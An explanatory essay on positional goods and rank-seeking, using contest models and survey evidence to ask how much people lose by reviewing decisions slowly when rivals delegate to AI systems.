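# Positional goods, status and the cost of restraint when others delegate to AI

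## What are positional goods, and what counts as restraint?

A positional good, such as high social standing, is worth less to its holder when other people have more of it or better versions of it. The value of an absolute good, such as a warm coat in winter, does not depend on what others have. Economists and philosophers have used this distinction since the 1970s to explain overwork, ever longer schooling and the disappointments of economic growth. It also bears on the newer choice people face of whether to let an artificial intelligence (AI) system decide and act for them or to go more slowly and make their own decisions.

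Suppose two people can each delegate to an AI system. One wants a knee that no longer hurts. Her system can compare surgeons, book the operation and plan the exercises afterwards, but if she checks each decision herself, the process takes three weeks longer. The other wants the best house in the street. His system can watch the market, value houses and bid within minutes, or he can wait overnight before making each offer. Suppose also that everyone else in town lets their systems act unchecked. If the patient checks, she has three more weeks of pain, but her knee ends up just as good, because her recovery doesn't depend on how healthy her neighbours' knees are. If the buyer waits, someone else gets the house, and he can't buy an equivalent because only one house can be the best in the street.

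### From Keynes to Hirsch

The British economist John Maynard Keynes drew much the same distinction before anyone had named it. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he asked how people might live a century later and divided their needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever the situation of others, and relative needs, which they feel only if satisfying them lifts them above others. Keynes thought people would soon satisfy their absolute needs well enough to turn their energies to other things. Such a preference is called saturating, because extra resources add less and less value, towards a ceiling. A linear preference is one for which each extra unit of resources is worth as much as the last. Keynes allowed that relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general level. He then largely set them aside and forecast that the economic problem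 might be solved or nearly so within a century, with a fifteen-hour week to keep people occupied.

The working week in rich countries has fallen from more than 60 hours in the late nineteenth century to fewer than 40, according to *The Economist*'s article *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left for humans?* Rivalry for rank may be one reason it is still far above the fifteen hours Keynes predicted, though people may also simply have wanted more comfort than he imagined. The article, which discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, also considers a world in which AI does all economically valuable work at almost no cost. Positional goods would still be scarce in that world, and people would still want to outdo one another, for example by holding tickets to the events that everybody else wants to attend.

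Fred Hirsch, the economist who coined the term "positional goods", made them central to his book *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He wanted to know why growth that had fed, clothed and housed most people in rich countries left them frustrated. Hirsch never defined the term precisely, so Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs a definition from his usage, with a limit on supply at its core. Hirsch distinguished the material economy, where machines and better methods can keep increasing output, from everything that people cannot multiply without spoiling it.

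The limit can be physical, as with natural landscapes and Old Master paintings, or social. A status symbol loses its point once everyone owns one, because people enjoyed it for its scarcity. Hirsch called this direct social scarcity. In other cases, people like a thing for its own sake, but crowds still ruin it. A holiday village may stay pretty after many tourists find it, but it is no longer undiscovered.

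Hirsch argued that as people satisfy their basic needs, they turn to suburban houses, leisure land and senior jobs, which economic growth cannot supply to everyone who now wants them. The result depends on how people get access. With free entry, the good becomes crowded. If owners can sell it, the richest bidders get it. When employers choose whom to hire, they ask for more and more schooling for jobs that once required less. Much of the extra effort cancels out. "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better," Hirsch wrote, in a line Drissen quotes in *A Losing Game*.

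### Why later writers redrew the class

Hirsch's category of positional goods includes many things with no obvious connection to rank. A stretch of shore is positional even if everyone who wants to own it only wants to swim. He called such goods positional because people's places in the distribution of income determine who gets them, regardless of why anyone wants them.

The economist Ugo Pagano thinks that this stretches the word too far. Natural resorts, he argues, are positional only in a weak sense (Pagano, in *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development*). One person could enjoy them with nobody else around, and rather more easily, and people of equal wealth and similar tastes could share them out evenly. Status and power are another matter, since nobody can exercise power unless somebody else undergoes it. Pagano expresses the difference as a number, *t*, the amount of a good that every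 other person consumes when one person consumes one unit of it:

- for a private good, such as a loaf of bread, *t* = 0;
- for a pure public good, such as national defence within one country, *t* = 1;
- for a pure positional good, *t* = −1.

When one person consumes a positional good, someone else must consume a negative amount of it, just as a football team's three-point lead is its rival's three-point deficit. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, can eat but has no one to outrank, and private, public and positional goods look alike until Friday arrives. People put too little into public goods because they ignore the benefit to others, and too much into positional goods because they ignore the negative amounts that others must take. Vatiero, in *The Institutional Microeconomics of Positional Goods*, follows Pagano and excludes goods that are called positional only because their total is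 fixed, on the view that ordinary economics can already analyse scarce goods such as parkland.

A positional good is one whose usefulness to its owner depends on how it compares with what others have. A nice suit, the economist Robert Frank observes in *Are Positional Externalities Different from Other Externalities?* (2004), is one that compares well with the suits around it. Some goods are more positional than others. *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) illustrates this with two choices. The first is between a house of 4,000 square feet among houses of 6,000 and a house of 3,000 among houses of 2,000. Frank reports that most people pick the smaller house, which is bigger than its neighbours. The second is between four weeks' holiday where others get six and two weeks where others get one, and most people pick the four weeks. Housing is therefore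 positional in Frank's sense, and holiday time is not, or is much less so.

Frank's class of positional goods, like Pagano's, excludes the swimmer's stretch of shore. But Tyssedal points out that Frank also includes goods that Hirsch leaves out. Frank counts housing as a whole, even though builders can always put up more houses and only the top places in the ranking of houses are necessarily limited.

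Tyssedal also thinks the redrawing lost something. If a good is scarce and nobody can make more of it, people will exhaust themselves competing for it even if none of them cares about status. That seems right, and it matters a great deal for anyone who prefers to decide slowly, because a fast bidder beats a slow one to the shore plot whatever their motives. Tyssedal proposes separate names for the two ideas. A "fixed-supply good" is one that nobody can multiply, whether or not anyone wants it for its rank. "Positional" keeps its narrower meaning, for goods that lose value to their holders as others get more or better ones.

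### Rank as an end, as a means and through price

Some people want rank for itself. Status is a person's rank in the eyes of others, usually within a fairly small reference group of people they compare themselves with. Frank argues that neighbours and colleagues matter much more in this comparison than distant strangers. Vatiero gives the example of the medieval towers of San Gimignano in Tuscany, which once numbered about eighty. Leading families built them to display their power and did not intend to live in them. Each tower stood a brick's width from the next, though a shared wall would have been cheaper. Vatiero's explanation is that the gap kept the cost high and so excluded families who could not afford a whole tower. Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, calls goods of this kind "position-defined". Coming first in a race, for example, means finishing ahead of everyone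 else, so no increase in supply will let a second runner do it.

In other cases, people want rank only as a means to something else. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift focused on these cases in a 2006 paper, whose abstract Brighouse posted earlier in *More on Positional Goods* (2004). They define a good as positional if its value to those who have it depends on their place in its distribution. Their main example is education. A bachelor's degree helps someone get a job if the other applicants don't have one, but it helps much less if they all have master's degrees.

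Tyssedal imagines a job market with ten people and three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most schooling. If all ten study for another year, the same three get the jobs. Their ten extra years of study may teach them something but don't create a fourth attractive job, and neither would cutting everyone's schooling. Tyssedal uses this example against a claim in the 2006 paper that taking some of a positional good away from those at the top makes those below them better off in at least one respect. In his example, taking schooling away from those at the top helps nobody unless it changes who comes in the top three.

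This situation is a contest, in which rivals spend effort or money and the prize depends on relative performance. Economists have a formal theory of how much rivals will spend. People can compete this way without envy. In Frank's example, a family of average means must keep up with what others spend on housing or send its children to below-average schools. The connection between rank and reward is looser for education than for status, though. Cass calls education "position-sensitive", meaning that its value depends on rank only because of how employers hire. If employers had to ignore qualifications beyond those a job requires, or drew lots among applicants, an extra degree would lose its competitive edge but keep its other uses, whereas no such change could make the value of first place in a race independent of rank.

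Rank can also matter through its effect on prices. When wealthy Londoners buy second homes in rural Wales, they drive up the cost of housing, and local children can no longer afford to stay where they grew up. Brighouse and Swift (2008), in *Educational Equality versus Educational Adequacy*, give this as a case of the rich winning a positional good. In the narrower vocabulary, the cottage is a fixed-supply good. A young couple who hoped to live in it, near their parents, would value it as much as ever. Although they never chose to compete for rank, they lose out because their money buys less housing now that other people have more money.

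All three routes can produce a positional externality, which is the loss that one person's gain in rank imposes on the people they overtake. Frank gives the example of a job candidate who wears an expensive tailored suit, which makes every other candidate's suit look a little worse by comparison.

Most goods have both positional and non-positional value. A house keeps out the rain however large the neighbours' houses are, but its size may also signal its owner's status. A degree brings both the pleasure of knowing a subject and an advantage over other applicants. Drissen therefore prefers to speak of goods with positional value. She also notes that a beachfront house can be positional on Hirsch's account because nobody can make more beachfront, and on Brighouse and Swift's because its owner enjoys it less as more of her friends acquire one.

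Even a healthy knee can be partly a positional good. According to Tyssedal, Brighouse and Swift call health a "latent" positional good because people want it mainly for itself, but it also helps them compete for jobs. If the patient moves furniture for a living and a rival's knee heals three weeks before hers, the rival may get a job they both want. And if other people's AI systems take all ten of the best surgeon's places for the month in an afternoon, the patient is in much the same position as the house buyer. So it is more useful to ask how much of a good's value to a given person disappears when others get ahead than to ask whether the good is positional.

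### Delegation and the three grades of restraint

Delegation means letting an AI system decide and act for a person without that person reviewing each step. Restraint means choosing to deliberate at human speed, review the AI's decisions or limit its use when faster delegation is available. Someone who has no access to AI is therefore not showing restraint.

The house buyer could adopt any of three grades of restraint. He could refuse to use AI, read the listings himself and telephone the agent. He could use the system to find and value houses but approve every viewing and bid himself, which would give him most of its knowledge but little of its speed. Or he could let it buy, sell and negotiate freely while he takes his time deciding what he wants a house for, and whether he wants to live in that street at all. In this third grade, he delegates the means but decides slowly about the ends.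 This depends on flexible influence, meaning resources and power whose use a person can decide later. If the system builds up savings, he can use them for almost anything he eventually decides, whereas buying the house already acts on one particular decision. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has drawn a similar contrast between competition, which AI might carry on at full speed, and deliberation, which people might want to keep for themselves.

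The penalty for restraint is what a person loses by staying restrained while rivals delegate, compared with delegating too. For the patient it is three weeks of pain, however many of her neighbours delegate, so long as she is not competing with them for a surgeon or a job. The buyer's penalty depends on what others do. He loses little by taking a night to consider an offer if nobody delegates, but he may lose the house if even one determined rival does.

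The penalty compares two choices open to one person while rivals delegate, so it measures the pressure on that person to delegate too, not what everyone gains if they all do. If ten buyers all delegate, they are still competing for one best house, as they were when all ten slept on their offers, but now none of them reviews the bids.

When does restraint make people lose much of what they want, and what can they pursue slowly with little loss? Where the loss would be large, can people reduce it, either by letting AI compete on their behalf while they deliberate or by adopting rules that bind all rivals at once?

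## How does caring about rank make slowness costly?

A person's end suffers from other people's speed if a faster rival would leave the person worse off even when their own outcome stays the same. The patient's end is absolute, because if a neighbour's knee heals in half the time, the patient's knee is as good as it was before. The house buyer's end is positional. Suppose he did get the best house in the street, and a neighbour's AI system then finds an architect, obtains planning permission and arranges for another floor within the year. The buyer still has all his rooms, but he no longer has the best house.

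Goods in fixed supply need a second version of the test. When a neighbour buys the shore plot next door, an owner who only wants to swim loses nothing, but someone still saving for a plot may miss out. So for things a person doesn't have yet, it makes more sense to hold their savings and decisions fixed and suppose a rival buys sooner. If the person is worse off only in this version, the harm comes from scarcity alone.

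People can also fail the first version of the test without being proud or envious. Frank (1996), in *Consumption Externalities and the Financing of Social Services*, borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen's work on what people need to take part in their society. Nearly everyone in Los Angeles has a car, so a resident without one can't meet ordinary social and work obligations. Someone who kept walking while the neighbours bought cars would be worse off, even though they still owned everything they had before.

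How much people mind waiting can depend partly on how long others wait. Frank argues that whether a person with tennis elbow minds waiting three weeks for a scan depends on how long they expected to wait. He notes that waits for non-emergency scans were longer in Canada than in the United States but did not seem to bother Canadians much, since everyone had to wait. The patient who checks her AI system's decisions might therefore resent her three extra weeks more if all her neighbours were treated immediately.

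### What slowness costs when only the amount matters

Suppose two people each start with 100 units of resources. One delegates and grows 20% richer every year, while the other reviews each decision and grows 10% richer. After ten years the first has 100 × 1.2¹⁰ = 619 units and the second has 100 × 1.1¹⁰ = 259. Both have the same saturating preference, valuing *c* units at *c*/(*c* + 10). This value approaches 1 as *c* grows and is one half at 10 units.

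The faster person ends up with a value of 0.984 and the slower one with 0.963, about 2% less. The slower person is still better off than at the start, when the value was 0.909. After twenty years the faster person has almost six times as much, but the difference in value has shrunk to about 1.2% because both values are now so close to the ceiling.

The two began tied in rank, but the slower person fell to last place in the first year, with 110 units against 120. If they care instead about their share of the combined total, the slower person does worse every year, going from 50% to 30% after ten years and to 15% after twenty.

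The loss of 2% is small partly because both people started high on the curve. If it took 1,000 units to get halfway to the ceiling, the slower person would have a value of 0.206 after ten years, against 0.382 for the faster person, a loss of 46%. With a linear preference, the loss would be 58%. These losses are large, but a slow person with no rival would lose just as much. So going slowly with an absolute good can mean a large loss, and the loss is small only when the person already has most of what they could use. Rivalry adds a further loss, which depends on what other people do.

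### A contest between two people

The standard model of that further loss comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who proposed it in 1980. A person's chance of winning is their share of the total effective effort, so someone who supplies 30 of 100 units has a 30% chance. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) uses a general version in which each contestant *i* has a separate function *f*, which converts effort *e* into effective effort:

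*pᵢ* = *fᵢ*(*eᵢ*) / (the sum of *f*(*e*) over all contestants)

Delegation changes *f*. Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth 100 to each, and neither gets their effort back, win or lose. If neither delegates, one unit of effort is one unit of effective effort. A person who spends *x* against a rival's *y* can expect to net 100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. One more unit of effort adds 100*y*/(*x* + *y*)² to the expected prize, so the person keeps adding effort until that gain falls to 1, the unit spent. The rivals are alike, so *x* = *y*, and the condition becomes 100/(4*x*) = 1. Each spends 25, wins half the time and nets 50 − 25 = 25 on average. Together they spend 50, half the value of the prize.

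If one of them delegates and each unit of that person's effort becomes four times as effective, the delegator's chance of winning is 4*x*/(4*x* + *y*). The delegator stops adding effort when 400*y*/(4*x* + *y*)² = 1, and the restrained rival stops when 400*x*/(4*x* + *y*)² = 1. Both conditions hold only if *x* = *y* = 16. The delegator wins 80% of the time and nets 80 − 16 = 64, while the restrained rival wins 20% of the time and nets 20 − 16 = 4. If both delegate, the fours cancel and each spends 25 and nets 25, as before.

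Delegation has costs of its own, such as fees, errors that nobody catches and less say over how the system pursues the prize. If these come to 10, one person's payoffs are:

| | Rival stays restrained | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Person stays restrained** | 25 | 4 |
| **Person delegates** | 54 | 15 |

Delegating yields 54 rather than 25 if the rival stays restrained, and 15 rather than 4 if the rival delegates, so it is the better choice either way. Both therefore delegate and get 15 each, though they would have got 25 each if both had stayed restrained, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The penalty for restraint when the rival delegates is 15 − 4 = 11.

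Raising the cost of delegation lowers the penalty but increases the loss, here 10, that each person bears when both delegate. If delegation costs *k*, the penalty is 21 − *k* and the loss is *k*. If delegation were free, the penalty would reach its maximum of 21, but both people could delegate without being worse off than before. As delegation gets more expensive, the pressure to match a rival weakens. When it costs more than 21, a person whose rival delegates does better to stay restrained and accept the 4, and when it costs more than 39, nobody delegates. The prisoner's dilemma exists only when the cost is between 0 and 21.

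### When a rival's lead is too large to fight

In the example, the restrained person cuts spending from 25 to 16 when the other delegates. A bigger lead discourages both further. If delegation multiplies effectiveness by *a*, each spends 100*a*/(1 + *a*)² and the restrained person nets 100/(1 + *a*)². Each spends about 8 with a tenfold advantage, leaving the restrained person a net gain of less than 1, and about 1 with a hundredfold advantage. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* notes that at least two contestants always remain active in a contest of this kind, so the restrained person never gives up entirely.

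Contestants waste less effort when one has a large advantage than when they are evenly matched. Their total effort falls from 50 between equals to 32 with a fourfold advantage and 17 with a tenfold one. As the advantage grows from fourfold to tenfold, the penalty for restraint rises only from 11 to about 14. It can't exceed 15, because that is all a delegator gets from an even contest with another delegator.

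With three people, somebody can drop out completely. If two of them delegate, each with the fourfold advantage, they spend 25 each, which makes 200 units of effective effort. A restrained third person's first unit of effort would add only about half a unit to their expected prize, so they spend nothing and get nothing. If the third person delegates too, all three net 100/9 − 10, or about 1.1. The penalty for restraint is then only 1.1, because the competition has used up nearly the whole prize. If four rivals all delegated, each would lose money, so at least one would do better to stay out. Losing so little by staying out is some comfort to a person who can live without the prize, but much less if the prize is a home near work and getting nothing is a disaster.

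The result also depends on there being some luck in who wins. Under Tullock's formula the weaker side sometimes wins, but in an all-pay auction the greatest effective effort always wins and everyone still pays. With the same fourfold advantage, the restrained person stays out three times in four and nets zero on average, while the delegator nets 75 before the cost of delegating. If both delegate, their efforts cost them as much as the prize is worth on average, so each loses the 10 spent on delegating. Once one person has delegated, the other therefore does better to stay restrained, and there is no prisoner's dilemma. The case for matching a faster rival is strongest where a weaker contender still has a decent chance of winning.

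### Overspending without an explicit prize

Most people who care about rank divide their income between things that others compare and things that others don't, rather than competing for a single prize. Frank built a formal model of this choice in *The Demand for Unobservable and Other Nonpositional Goods* (1985). He observed that people know what cars their acquaintances drive but not what insurance they have, so comparison affects spending on cars much more. As a result, people spend too much on positional goods and too little on everything else.

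In a simple example, each person has 100 units of time to split between earning money for a house and free time. Satisfaction is house × free time × (house ÷ average house). Without the last term, everyone would split their time equally and get 50 × 50 = 2,500. With it, each person does best to put two-thirds of their time into the house. Because everyone does this, the average house rises to 66.7, nobody's house is above average, and each person gets only 66.7 × 33.3 = 2,222.

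If one person goes back to the 50–50 split alone, their house is three-quarters of the average and their satisfaction falls by about 16%, to 50 × 50 × 0.75 = 1,875. If everyone went back together, each person's satisfaction would rise by 12.5%. The example doesn't depend on anyone being unintelligent or mistaken about what they want.

The waste comes from a positional externality. In the example, a 1% rise in average house size lowers everyone else's satisfaction by about 1%. People who build bigger houses don't take this effect into account, which is the argument for taxing or limiting such spending.

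Comparison produces the waste only when it matters more in one area than in the other. Frank argues that if people compared themselves equally in both, there would be no arms race, because the advantage of being ahead in one would exactly offset the disadvantage of being behind in the other. For example, if satisfaction also depends on free time ÷ average free time, everyone goes back to the 50–50 split. So a person who deliberates slowly is at a disadvantage when others can see the results of faster decisions but can't see, or don't admire, the time spent thinking.

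### How higher incomes can leave people worse off

Frank's argument raises the question of what happens when everyone gets richer, as people may if AI increases productivity. Hopkins and Kornienko (2004), in *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, model buying decisions as a game in which a person's status is their rank in the consumption of one positional good. In equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own spending, each person spends more on that good than is efficient.

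In equilibrium, the poorest person has no reason to spend extra on status, because they will come last anyway. Those just above must spend enough to stay ahead of the poorest, those above them must spend enough to stay ahead in turn, and so on up the scale. In a richer society, almost everyone spends more on conspicuous consumption. People on any given income are also worse off than people on the same income in a poorer society, because the same income gives them a lower rank when others have more. In Hopkins and Kornienko's earlier working paper (2002), people in the more affluent society also spend a larger proportion of their income on the positional good.

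*Status, Affluence, and Inequality*, a later paper by Hopkins and Kornienko, has a stronger result. It compares people who hold the same rank before and after a change in incomes. Raising the incomes of the poorest makes them better off, but it also increases competition, which can leave people in the middle worse off even though they have more money too.

A two-person example, much simpler than their model, illustrates the mechanism. Satisfaction is visible spending × other spending, multiplied by 1.5 for whoever has the higher visible spending. The richer person buys first and has an income of 100, and the poorer person has 80. To deter the poorer person from overtaking, the richer one must spend 63 on visible goods instead of the preferred 50, and gets a satisfaction of about 3,490. If the incomes rise to 105 and 100, the poorer person can afford a much stronger challenge, so the richer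 one must spend 79 on visible goods to stay ahead. The poorer person's satisfaction rises from 1,600 to 2,500, while the richer person's falls to about 3,090 despite the higher income.

The gap between rivals matters more here than the general level of wealth. If AI helps weaker performers most, it could narrow that gap and so make each rival work harder to stay ahead. If it helps the strongest most, it will widen the gap, which eases the competition in a model of pure rank.

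However, people may care about more than rank. Hopkins (2021) points out in *Cardinal Sins?* that if only rank counts, extra income at the very top changes nothing for those below, who were already behind. He analyses people who also care about distance. In the simplest case, status is α(*x* − *µ*), where *x* is a person's own visible spending, *µ* is the average and α is how much the person minds the difference. Suppose both people in the earlier example of unequal growth spend everything they have. The slower one is last after a year, and if only rank matters, nothing gets worse after that. If distance matters, the slower person's status keeps falling, because their spending is 5 units below the pair's average after one year and 180 below it after ten.

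Hopkins finds that when people dislike being behind and enjoy being ahead, higher incomes for the rich can push the middle classes to spend more and leave them with lower utility, even though their own incomes haven't changed. He cites studies in which spending by the rich affects what others spend, an effect that concern for rank alone cannot explain.

Who would gain from general restraint also depends on which comparisons people make. If people compare themselves only with those above them, other people's spending doesn't harm the richest. Hopkins likens them to a factory that pollutes a river upstream of everyone else. The spending pattern that is best for society can then leave them worse off. If people also enjoy looking down on others, even the rich compete, and cutting back together can benefit everybody.

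### AI adoption as an arms race

Since late 2025, several authors have applied this kind of reasoning directly to AI. In all their models, people or organisations can adopt AI faster than is good for them collectively. The models rest on different assumptions, and concern for rank is only one of them.

In Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, people who rely on AI build up a stock of reasoning that they couldn't reproduce or check themselves. A person's payoff is their output, minus a penalty if it falls below the average:

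*u* = *y* − χ × max(0, *ȳ* − *y*)

Here *y* is the person's output, *ȳ* is the average, and χ is the strength of competitive pressure, for example through lower wages or the risk of losing a job. If delegators produce 120, a restrained worker produces 100 and χ is 0.5, the worker loses 20 units of output and another 10 for being below average. When everyone is alike, they all produce the average and nobody incurs the penalty, but the threat of it still encourages them to use more AI. The arms race in this model comes entirely from assuming that χ is above zero. Meng's conclusion that people over-adopt AI doesn't rest only on that assumption, because each person's reliance on AI also makes a widespread failure more likely and leaves fewer people able to check the AI's work.

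*Cognitive Debt* also treats the cost of delegation as less straightforward than the 10 in the two-person contest. Meng assumes that much of the cost comes later, that quick productivity gains hide it, and that some of it falls on others. If two rivals think delegation costs 10 when it really costs 30, both will still delegate, and each will end up with −5.

Wang (2025), in *Hope, Signals, and Silicon*, studies research assistants who accept low pay in the hope of a place on a doctoral programme. AI makes all of them more productive, but the number of places stays the same. Suppose 10 places all go to people with strong applications, and AI raises the number of strong applications from 20 to 50. The chance that a strong application succeeds then falls from one in two to one in five. Wang shows that the assistants can end up worse off despite being more productive. AI also makes polished routine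 work a weaker sign of ability, so careful supervisors give more credit to original contributions they can watch develop.

Some evidence from before generative AI suggests that academic competition escalates like this. Wang cites research by David Card and Stefano DellaVigna on the five leading economics journals. Between the 1970s and the early 2010s, submissions nearly doubled while the number of published articles fell, and the acceptance rate dropped from about 15% to 6%. Published papers also became almost three times as long. Some of the extra length may have made the papers better, so it was not necessarily all waste.

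Finance is a purer case of people chasing the same gains. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models investors who use AI to find patterns that predict prices. Trading on a pattern weakens it. In the model, a pattern loses half its value in ln 2/(θ + δ) months, where θ is the natural monthly rate of decay and δ is the extra decay from AI trading. The baseline θ of 0.012 gives a half-life of about 58 months without AI. Meng and Chen put the half-life at about 18 months when 70% of institutions use AI, which implies that AI trading wears patterns out roughly twice as fast as natural decay does. When everyone uses similar AI, the net gain over the market is zero, but everyone keeps paying for the systems. Meng and Chen call this a Red Queen equilibrium, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

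That result depends on how similar the systems are. The extra decay δ is proportional to the correlation between different systems' signals, which Meng and Chen set at 0.6. If the correlation were zero, one investor's AI would not speed up the decay of another's discoveries. Their empirical work consists of simulations calibrated to real filings, so it illustrates the model more than it tests it.

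Other models deal with countries and companies that race to build AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines an economy's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a positive number that measures rivalry. This formula expresses the sorting test, since if an economy's own capability stays fixed, each extra unit of its rival's lowers its security by ψ. Safety work slows each side's progress, so both sides cut it to the minimum.

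The formula doesn't quite show that rivalry drives the race. It includes only capability, so each side would do best to go at full speed even if ψ were zero. If ψ is 1, two equal countries are exactly as secure when both race as when both pause, and if ψ is less than 1, both are better off if both race. The claim that both lose by racing must therefore rest on the danger of AI that pursues the wrong goals, which is in the paper's argument but not in this formula.

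*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) assumes more directly that acceleration beats restraint whatever competitors do. Its reasons are that users prefer the system others already use, that early leaders collect more data and talent, and that the first to arrive may capture the whole market. These reasons are plausible for some markets, but they need to be checked in each case. In the two-person contest, the same assumption failed when delegation cost more than 21.

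People can face a prisoner's dilemma without caring about rank. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, finds one among people who accept AI output without verifying it. Each saves time, but together they lower the standards of knowledge that all of them depend on. They are worse off because those shared standards fall, not because anyone has overtaken them.

Hila also emphasises that people who meet repeatedly, talk to each other and share norms can sometimes avoid such traps. This applies to the two-person contest as well. Suppose the rivals meet repeatedly, and each will delegate forever once the other has. Delegating first brings 54 instead of 25 once, then 15 instead of 25 in every later round. Restraint is the better choice if each person values the next round at least 74% as much as the present one. But each must be able to see whether the other has delegated,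 which may be difficult when the work happens on someone else's computer.

### When competition makes the prize bigger

Almost all these arguments assume that the prize is fixed, but effort sometimes enlarges it. Rival laboratories searching for a drug may learn from each other's failures, and a firm that holds a design contest may get a better design. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) partly accounts for this by giving contestants a baseline gain in addition to what they win. In that model, AI makes routine effort more productive for everyone, so even contestants who lose could benefit from using it.

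*Rent-Seeking Contest When the Prize Increases with Aggregate Efforts* (Chung, 1996) extends Tullock's model to prizes that grow as the rivals try harder. Each person's effort helps the others by enlarging the prize but harms them by reducing their chance of winning it. Chung shows that total effort is still excessive.

Excessive effort can still be better than none, however. Suppose the prize is 20 times the square root of total effective effort. Two rivals who don't delegate spend 225 between them, though 100 would give the largest surplus over cost. The prize is then 300, and each nets 37.5. If both delegate and their effort becomes four times as effective, they spend 900 between them, the prize grows to 1,200, and each nets 140 after paying 10 for delegation. They still spend too much, but both are far better off than when neither delegated.

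If only one rival delegates, the other finds it pointless to compete and gets nothing. The penalty for restraint is therefore 140, compared with 11 when the prize was fixed. This still isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because the rivals do better when both delegate than when both hold back. An agreement to stay restrained would spare them the penalty but leave each with 37.5, instead of the 140 each gets when both delegate.

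## Which things do people value by comparison with others?

Much of the theory of rivalry depends on how much people mind falling behind, and theory alone can't settle that. If they hardly mind it for most goods, someone who decides slowly has little to fear from faster neighbours. Economists have tried to measure how much people mind since the 1990s, first by asking them to choose between imaginary worlds and later by observing people who had learned what others earn or own.

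### Choosing between two worlds

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998), in *Is More Always Better?*, asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between hypothetical worlds. In one world, the respondent earned $50,000 a year and others earned $25,000. In the other, the respondent earned $100,000 and others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both, so respondents could buy half as much in the first world, yet about half of them preferred it. Only about 20% chose to be ahead of others on holidays, where the options were one week off while others had none, or two weeks off while others had four. Respondents cared most about rank when the question was about their own looks or a supervisor's praise.

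Solnick and Hemenway asked about more goods in *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?* (2005). This time 33% chose to earn $50,000 and be ahead of others rather than earn $100,000 and be behind. When the amounts were four times as large, 48% chose to be ahead. That fits Keynes's view that relative needs remain after people have satisfied their absolute ones. Health and safety were among the least positional items, as the economist Robin Hanson reported in the blog post *Mea Culpa*. Hanson had just complained that Frank's book *Luxury Fever* offered no evidence that the activities Frank wanted to tax were more positional than those he wanted to subsidise, but he then found four articles by other researchers with data on the question.

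A single choice shows only whether someone cares about rank more or less than a certain amount. In *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001) therefore asked 325 students at the University of Costa Rica a series of questions. The students chose between two societies on behalf of an imaginary grandchild, to help them forget their own circumstances. In society A, the grandchild would earn 300,000 colones a month (about $1,000 at the time) and the average would be 360,000. In society B, the average would be 240,000, and the grandchild's income fell from 300,000 in the first question to 200,000 in the last. The income at which a student switched from B to A shows how much they would sacrifice for a better relative position.

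Alpizar and colleagues turn this point into a "degree of positionality", γ. In the simpler of their two formulas,

satisfaction = *x* / *x̄*ᵞ

where *x* is a person's own income and *x̄* is the average. If γ is 0, other people's incomes don't matter. If γ is 1, nothing matters except how the person's income compares with the average. A student who accepts B at 285,000 colones but refuses it at 270,000 has a γ between 0.125 and 0.25.

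The students' average γ was 0.56 for housing, 0.55 for cars, 0.45 for income and 0.41 for both insurance and holidays. With a γ of 0.56, a person whose house stays the same while everyone else's doubles in value is as much worse off as if their own house had lost 32% of its value. For holidays, the equivalent loss is 25%. The goods rank in the order Frank would expect, but the differences between them are small. Alpizar and colleagues warn that a questionnaire makes all goods equally visible, so insurance and holidays may be less positional in real life.

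Few students had a γ near the average. For income, 44% had a γ below 0.125, which means that doubling everyone else's income would bother them no more than an 8% pay cut. Half of these preferred society A even when the grandchild would earn the same in both, so they apparently liked the idea of living among richer people. At the other extreme, 31% still chose B in the last question, where the grandchild would earn a third less than in A and be the same percentage below the average. They may have cared about the gap in colones, which was smaller in B. But Alpizar and colleagues suspect that some students saved effort with a rule such as "always choose B". Without the students who gave the same answer for every good, the average γ rises to 0.63 for housing and falls to 0.38 for holidays.

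### From looks to safety

Later surveys have found a similar order. Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson surveyed a random sample of Swedes for *Do You Enjoy Having More than Others?* (2007) and found that income and cars were highly positional on average, unlike leisure and car safety. A French survey using Solnick and Hemenway's method produced mostly consistent results.

The largest of these replications, the German study *Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024), questioned 1,552 people and let them say that they had no preference. For income, the options were €3,000 a month while others got €2,000, or €4,000 while others got €6,000. A third chose €3,000, the highest share of positional answers for any of the six items, but a large share chose €4,000 and relatively few were indifferent. A child's intelligence was the only item for which more people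 chose to be ahead than to have more.

| Good | How far people value it by comparison |
|---|---|
| Own looks, a supervisor's praise | Strongest concern for rank in Solnick and Hemenway's 1998 survey |
| Clothes for a job interview | 62% chose to be better dressed than others (Solnick and Hemenway, 2005) |
| A child's intelligence | More people chose rank than amount (Behringer and colleagues) |
| Housing and cars | γ of 0.56 and 0.55 (Alpizar and colleagues) |
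| Income | γ of 0.45 (Alpizar and colleagues); 33% chose rank (Behringer and colleagues) |
| Insurance and holidays | γ of 0.41 for each (Alpizar and colleagues) |
| Free time | 25% chose longer hours than necessary, but shorter than other people's (Behringer and colleagues) |
| Debt | 16% chose to owe more, but less than others (Behringer and colleagues) |
| Health and safety | Among the least positional items in Solnick and Hemenway's 2005 survey |

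The order is approximate because the questions differed and the shares depend on the amounts on offer. Many two-world questions offer a large lead over other people. Solnick's later research suggests that Americans want to be "just ahead of the Joneses", as the University of Vermont put it, so some may want to be ahead but be unwilling to give something up for a lead that large.

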